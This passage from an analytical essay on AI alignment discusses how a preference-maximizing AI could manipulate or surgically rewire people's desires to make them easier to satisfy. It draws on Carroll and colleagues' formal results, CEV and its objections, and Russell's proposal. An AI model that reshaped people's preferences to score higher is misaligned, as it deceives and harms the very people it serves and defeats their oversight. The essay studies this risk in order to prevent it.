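St. Jules favours views on which satisfying a preference is good but creating a satisfied preference is neutral. One version counts only preferences that exist now, which is the second row of the table. Another counts preferences that will exist whatever anyone chooses. When an ordinary person is choosing, this version includes future preferences that the first leaves out. But a machine that ran the planet would influence nearly every desire formed later, so hardly any would qualify. St. Jules also mentions a compromise in which new preferences count but must clear some threshold before they can justify replacing old ones. The threshold would serve the same purpose as *w*, and would need to grow with the number of years at stake. He expects these views to give less priority to preventing human extinction, because they don't count it as a loss if happy people never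 come to exist.

### The same problem in AI research

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the problem a general mathematical form. It starts with the standard model of a machine that takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects rewards, then adds a variable for the person's state of mind. This variable determines how the person rates each action, and the machine's actions can change it.

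In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them, so the first exposure scores minus 100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates every later exposure at plus 100. The system breaks even after two steps, and if it plans for three or more it will always convert him. Ana and Ben's surgery has the same structure, with one loss followed by steady gains. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases in which a person has two possible sets of desires and cannot return to the original one. A machine that scores each moment by the person's desires at that moment will change those desires if the long-run average reward is higher afterwards and the machine plans far enough ahead.

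They then compare eight criteria for what the machine should maximize.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Changing the person pays |
| Final | The person's at the end | Early objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in old desires, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the machine | Rules out improving on that, and can still reward influence |
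| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if desires develop as they would have without the machine | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | Allows quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged | One set of desires chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of desires the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

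The initial criterion, which counts only people's original desires, looks safe, so its failure is the least expected. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that follows his original ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him one permanently, even though he is miserable. The criterion removes the reward for creating desires that are easy to satisfy, but it does not stop the machine from changing people while giving them what they first wanted.

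Requiring unambiguous improvement is the most cautious criterion. The machine may adopt a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, whatever desires they came to have. A few helpful plans might pass if the machine were an ordinary recommender system. Almost none would pass if it were a superoptimizer, because it could change Ana's desires so that she objected to practically anything. It could not give the present Ana cello lessons if she could come to want silence.

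Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows perfectly what people want and how their desires will change, and they still find no criterion that works in every case. This supports the earlier conclusion that better information about what people want would not prevent rewiring. They acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about moving from one state of mind to another, such as Ana's desire not to be rewired. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat people whose desires change.

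Later work has mostly tried to define which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that designers need to know what caused a change to tell which kind it is. A change the machine made by surgery would presumably count as illegitimate, even if Ana was content afterwards. A change that happened over months of conversation would be harder to classify.

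*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five limits on how a system may influence people. The system should keep their desires from conflicting, leave them able to endorse the result, restrict how far and how fast it changes them, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and preserve their options when it is unsure what they want. Rewiring Ana would stay within several of these limits. Her desires no longer conflict, she has no false beliefs, and she endorses the outcome, because Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the desires a person ends up with.

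The limit on the amount of change protects Ana the most. At each step, it compares a person's desires with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention or a human tutor. It caps both the distance at each step and the total over all steps. A lasting change adds to this total at every step. If the cap on the total is 10 and the system gives Ana a permanent love of music that counts as a distance of 1, the total exceeds the cap on the eleventh step. Over a long life, the rule would therefore forbid good teaching as well as surgery, unless the baseline already included the teaching. Kanwal and Tran say that such choices are normative, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose desires come from addiction.

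Holding people to their old desires has a cost of its own, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, estimate with a mathematical model. Each simulated person has an assistant that learns the person's values from the past and pulls the person back towards them. Meanwhile the values that suit current conditions drift at a steady speed *v*. In the version with a single person, that person's values end up behind by

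*v* (*a* + *l*) / (*l k*),

where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *l* is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and *k* is how fast the person adapts to new conditions. At the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40*v*, twice what it would be with no pull. At a pull of 0.5 it is 120*v*. In simulations of a sudden change in conditions, people with strongly pulling assistants stayed badly adapted, and they went on using the assistants because the two still agreed with each other.

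Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should hold a person to their values less firmly when those values no longer suit the conditions. To do this, the assistant would need to know which values do. They assume in their model that the drift is in the right direction, and they admit that the model cannot distinguish a healthy change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights. An assistant that held people to their old values might protect against that erosion.

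## Does extrapolating people's values avoid the problem?

An assistant that relies less on people's outdated values has to know which values are outdated. Muehlhauser and Helm would defer to what people would decide if they knew more and had reflected for longer. They call working this out value extrapolation, and they argue for it partly on evidence that people know their present desires poorly.

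### How well people know what they want

Their main evidence is an experiment with a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Their explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their other explanations. Some must have been invented, such as when someone who had picked a blonde praised the woman's dark hair.

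Muehlhauser and Helm get two details of Johansson and colleagues' study wrong. They say the participants were men, though 70 were women. They also present "I like her smile" as a reason invented by someone who had originally chosen a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues report nearly the same remark from someone who had chosen a smiling woman and still gave the real reason while looking at a solemn one.

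Later experiments have repeated the basic result, though detection rates vary. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about 10% of swaps at the time but more than half when asked afterwards, which suggests that some people notice a swap but don't mention it at first.

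*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 people who made their choices on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. People choosing between colour photographs correctly identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned, but people choosing between faces identified only 20 of 68. Pupils also widened at unmentioned swaps, as they do in surprise. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never mentioned a swap, nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture in front of them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable.

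So the experiment is better evidence that people's stated reasons are unreliable than that people don't know what they want. A quick choice between two strangers' faces also reflects a very weak preference. Ana asked for cello lessons, and it would be much harder to persuade her that she had asked for a drum kit.

Muehlhauser and Helm extend the point to moral judgement, which they say depends on things like the smell of fresh bread, a trace of fart spray too faint to notice, and feeling clean. This evidence has not held up well. Judging by its title, the study they cite for bread is about task performance and helping. The fart spray experiment is part of research on whether disgust makes people judge more harshly. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, a study with 1,412 participants, found no direct effect. *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications,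 records that several laboratories failed to repeat a similar result with a disgusting taste.

For cleanliness, they cite a 2010 study that found harsher judgements among people who had been reading about being clean, according to The Psychologist. A 2008 study by other researchers had found that cleanliness made people more lenient. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* repeated the 2008 experiments with samples large enough to be almost certain of detecting the original effect, and did not find it. In *Clean Data*, Schnall defended the original work by arguing that people in the replication judged nearly everything so severely that no difference could show. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience* lists successful, failed and inconclusive replication attempts.

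The rewiring argument does not depend on any of this. The case for extrapolation doesn't depend much on it either, because we can see without experiments that people often wish they wanted something else.

### From second-order desires to CEV

Muehlhauser and Helm use three cases to introduce second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, but wishes he did. A machine that counted only first-order desires would keep giving Mary cake, even though she wishes she didn't want it.

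They suggest that a machine should serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had formed their desires in ways they approve of. People would adjust both their particular desires and their general views about what to want until the two agreed. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, and call theories that define a person's good in roughly this way ideal preference theories.

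In a later LessWrong post, Muehlhauser and a co-author using the name crazy88 trace the idea back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874. They illustrate it with someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. What is good for this person seems to depend on what they would want if they knew. But a fully informed person would never want to look up when a film starts, although doing so may be good for someone who doesn't know. Several philosophers therefore ask what an ideal version of a person would *advise* the actual person to do.

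Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Muehlhauser and Helm worked, adapted the idea for machines in 2004. He described coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. CEV extrapolates the wishes of humanity as a whole, and a machine following it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

These extrapolation proposals are all still desire satisfaction theories. They replace people's current desires with the ones people would have after extrapolation, so Muehlhauser and Helm reject only the goal of satisfying current desires.

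Muehlhauser and Helm claim six advantages for extrapolation. It uses what people would want after reflection instead of what they happen to want today, and it leaves room for moral progress after someone switches the machine on. Reflection may also remove contradictions within a person's values and simplify values that evolution and culture made complicated, so the result should be easier to use as a machine's goal. Finally, different people's values may converge. For example, if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, they will have less to disagree about if both learn that neither exists.

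Removing contradictions and conflicts would address the two reasons Muehlhauser and Helm gave for expecting a machine to rewire people. It would not address the resources needed to satisfy desires, which were the reason for replacing *all* of Ana's and Ben's desires instead of two. The claim about simplicity is also doubtful. Someone who learns more about music usually finds more things to want from it. The worship example works only because both desires rest on a factual mistake, whereas Ana's and Ben's desires to win Sunday's race do not.

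### The hidden utility function

A machine needs a consistent set of values to extrapolate from, but people's choices are inconsistent. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a consistent set may still exist inside the brain. They distinguish the brain's model-free valuation, which favours actions that were rewarded before, from its model-based valuation, which predicts and evaluates the result of each action. If Ben's usual bakery closes, model-free valuation may lead him to keep going there out of habit, while model-based valuation would lead him somewhere else.

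An earlier method for learning a person's utility function treated inconsistent choices as random errors. Muehlhauser and Helm propose treating them as cases in which the cruder system overrode the model-based one. Researchers could use neuroscience to predict when this happens, then extract a "hidden" utility function from the model-based system. They call the proposal only a preliminary step.

The two systems predict rewards differently, but they may still find the same things rewarding. Mary can use foresight to plan a trip to the cake shop, so isolating her model-based system would not reveal her wish to be free of cake. Habit is also unlikely to explain the disease experiment, in which people's choices changed with the wording, because few of them can have had a habit of choosing between vaccination programmes. Later neuroscience has also weakened the case for the division itself. Anne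 Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that researchers had been too confident in matching the two kinds of algorithm to two separate processes in the mind. The brain may still contain a consistent utility function, but there is no good reason to expect it in the model-based system.

### Does extrapolation stop rewiring?

Let *D(s)* be the desires people have in state *s*, as before, and let *E* be a procedure that extrapolates them. Let *D*₀ be the desires people had on some date before the machine could influence them. The machine could count how many of the desires in either of these sets come true:

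*E(D(s))* or *E(D*₀*)*.

Suppose that on reflection Ana stops wanting to live alone, and Ben decides that he wants to run his best race, whoever wins. They now have nine desires and no conflicts, so a machine can satisfy all nine without surgery. If it counts *E(D(s))*, it can still do better by giving them ten easy desires, provided those desires would survive reflection. A superoptimizer could ensure that they would by building people who would want to lie on the ground however much they learned. If it counts *E(D*₀*)*, the rewired world scores zero, because the original Ana and Ben would not have wanted any of it.

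Extrapolation therefore prevents rewiring only if the people whose values are extrapolated are fixed in advance. Muehlhauser and Helm don't say when to fix this group, and they list whose values to extrapolate as an open question. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, part of an online guide to AI alignment, is more careful and refers to what "currently existing humans" would want. The post by crazy88 and Muehlhauser quotes another writer's explanation that the machine should extrapolate once and then act on the result.

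Fixing the starting point resembles the earlier proposal to count only people's original desires, which would lock those desires in. Extrapolation reduces this problem. If Ben would want the machine to respect any later change of mind that he reached freely, that wish belongs to *E(D*₀*)*, and the machine will help with his bakery next spring. But the starting date still has to be early enough. If people have already spent a month with a warm chatbot and come to want AI companionship, the starting set would include that desire, and reflection might not remove it.

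The extrapolation procedure must also be fixed in advance. Suppose Ana would end up preferring silence if she considered the case for a quiet life first, and music if she considered it last. A machine that could choose the order, and whose score depended on the outcome, would choose the order that leads to silence, because silence is easier to supply. This would amount to rewiring a simulation of Ana through argument. To prevent this, the machine must treat Ana's extrapolated values as a fact to discover and have no influence over what they are.

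Even then, extrapolation changes desires, if only hypothetically. Nobody alters the real Ana, which is important to her, but the machine shapes her surroundings to suit a person she has never been. If the wiser Ana finds Iceland dull, the real Ana may never get to go. The advice version of the theory helps, because the wiser Ana could find Iceland dull and still recommend the trip to someone who longs for it.

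Extrapolation also differs from rewiring in why desires change. The rewiring machine picks new desires because they are easy to satisfy, while extrapolation is supposed to follow what a person learns and concludes. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he did not want a machine to count this as a reason to give him heroin. He thought the addict's life should be judged by his present values, including his views about acquiring new desires. By the same reasoning, Ana's contentment after surgery does not count as a reason to perform it.

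Requiring that people's second-order desires endorse a change is not enough. Checking for endorsement after the surgery protects nobody, since the machine can rewrite those desires too. Checking beforehand is better but still not sufficient. A gay man raised in a hostile town may sincerely wish that he desired women, and a soldier may wish that he felt less pity. Muehlhauser and Helm's condition that people approve of the processes that shaped their desires could rule out the first wish, if the man would reject the bullying that produced it. But the condition then relies on another of his attitudes, which growing up in the town may also have shaped.

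### Objections to an ideal self

The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal preference theories in 1994, and crazy88 and Muehlhauser ask whether these objections also defeat CEV for a single person. The first is that a person has too many ideal selves. An informed Ana at thirty and an informed Ana at sixty may give conflicting advice, and choosing one of them looks arbitrary.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. An ideal adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. She might then be unable to evaluate them fairly, or the process might drive her mad. The other objection is that an adviser used to a perfect existence might see Ana's ordinary life as most people see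 life with severe brain damage, and conclude that Ana would be better off dead.

The two authors reply with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine simulates many versions of Ana, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. This combines their views without requiring any of them to have amnesia. The authors concede that the last objection may still stand. Yudkowsky replied to it in his comment that the ideal Ana would be reacting to a loss compared with her own position, and that a consistent extrapolation would judge outcomes instead of losses. Another commenter thought the obvious advice would be to improve the real Ana's life rather than end it.

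"Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV" also points out that Sobel's targets are definitions of a person's good, which have to be right in every case, while CEV is a method of estimating that good and only needs to be roughly right. That is a fair reply to Sobel, but it is less reassuring when a superoptimizer uses the estimate. If the estimate omits something people value, the machine will give it up entirely for a tiny gain elsewhere. Muehlhauser and Helm list how well values would survive imperfect extrapolation as an open question. Arbital recommends CEV only to someone who trusts their ability to align a superintelligence perfectly.

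The parliament's designers also have to choose which versions of Ana get a seat. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this kind of worry in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), arguing that different ways of idealizing someone can produce different values, and that there may be no fact about the person that makes one way correct. Carlsmith thinks people can still use imagined wiser selves as advisers, but at some point they have to decide what to care about. A programmer who picks *E* makes part of that decision for everyone.

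Jordi Vallverdú objects to Muehlhauser and Helm's argument on the grounds that every community has its own moral code. This did little to weaken their tests, but it matters more here because different people's extrapolated values may not converge. However, Vallverdú allows for a minimal set of shared rules, and CEV can work with whatever agreement exists. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. We don't know how much people would agree on between these two extremes.

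Vallverdú also complains that the chapter ignores the body, which he thinks shapes what any creature feels and wants. He concludes that superoptimizers will have an ethics of their own. That doesn't follow for a machine whose goal is a formula, since it need not feel anything. His point about the body is more troubling for extrapolation, because a version of Ana who thinks a thousand times faster and never gets tired or hungry has lost much of what made her want cello lessons and a house with her sister.

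Muehlhauser and Helm's remaining questions are partly practical. They ask whether a machine could compute an extrapolation, whether it would keep the resulting values while improving itself, and whether it could run the process without unacceptable harm. Harm is possible because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and a parliament would need a great many such simulations.

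Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objects that it would be wrong to create any agent that decides humanity's fate, even if CEV worked. An extrapolated humanity might share this objection and tell the agent to do very little, but only after someone had already built it.

### Other ways out

The failure of desire satisfaction as a direct goal is a reason to look for another goal, but not a reason to choose extrapolation in particular. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replies that machines much more intelligent than people should be able to learn what people value, as friends do. This may well be true, but the machine that rewires Ana and Ben already knows their values perfectly, so learning people's values is not enough to prevent the problem.

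Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but begins uncertain about what they are and learns from people's behaviour. Because it might be wrong, it has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. But uncertainty alone does not remove the incentive to rewire people. If the machine is 80% sure that Ana wants a cello rather than a violin, it can ask her, or it can operate on her to make her want to lie down and then be certain of what she wants. It will prefer asking only if its goal refers to the preferences she had before the operation. Standard mathematical versions of the proposal ensure this by treating a person's preferences as a fixed quantity to estimate. Russell's proposal therefore needs the same fixed starting point as CEV. A designer could combine the two by making the machine uncertain about people's extrapolated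 values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, departs further from Muehlhauser and Helm. It argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. Most people would already accept, without a theory of ideal preferences, that a doctor must not make patients easier to please by operating on their desires. But someone still has to state the norm, and a superoptimizer told to maximize compliance would look for loopholes, as with any other rule. The approach is more promising for systems that have a limited job and do not maximize anything across the whole world. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument gives some reason to prefer such systems, although they assume from the start that somebody will build a superoptimizer.
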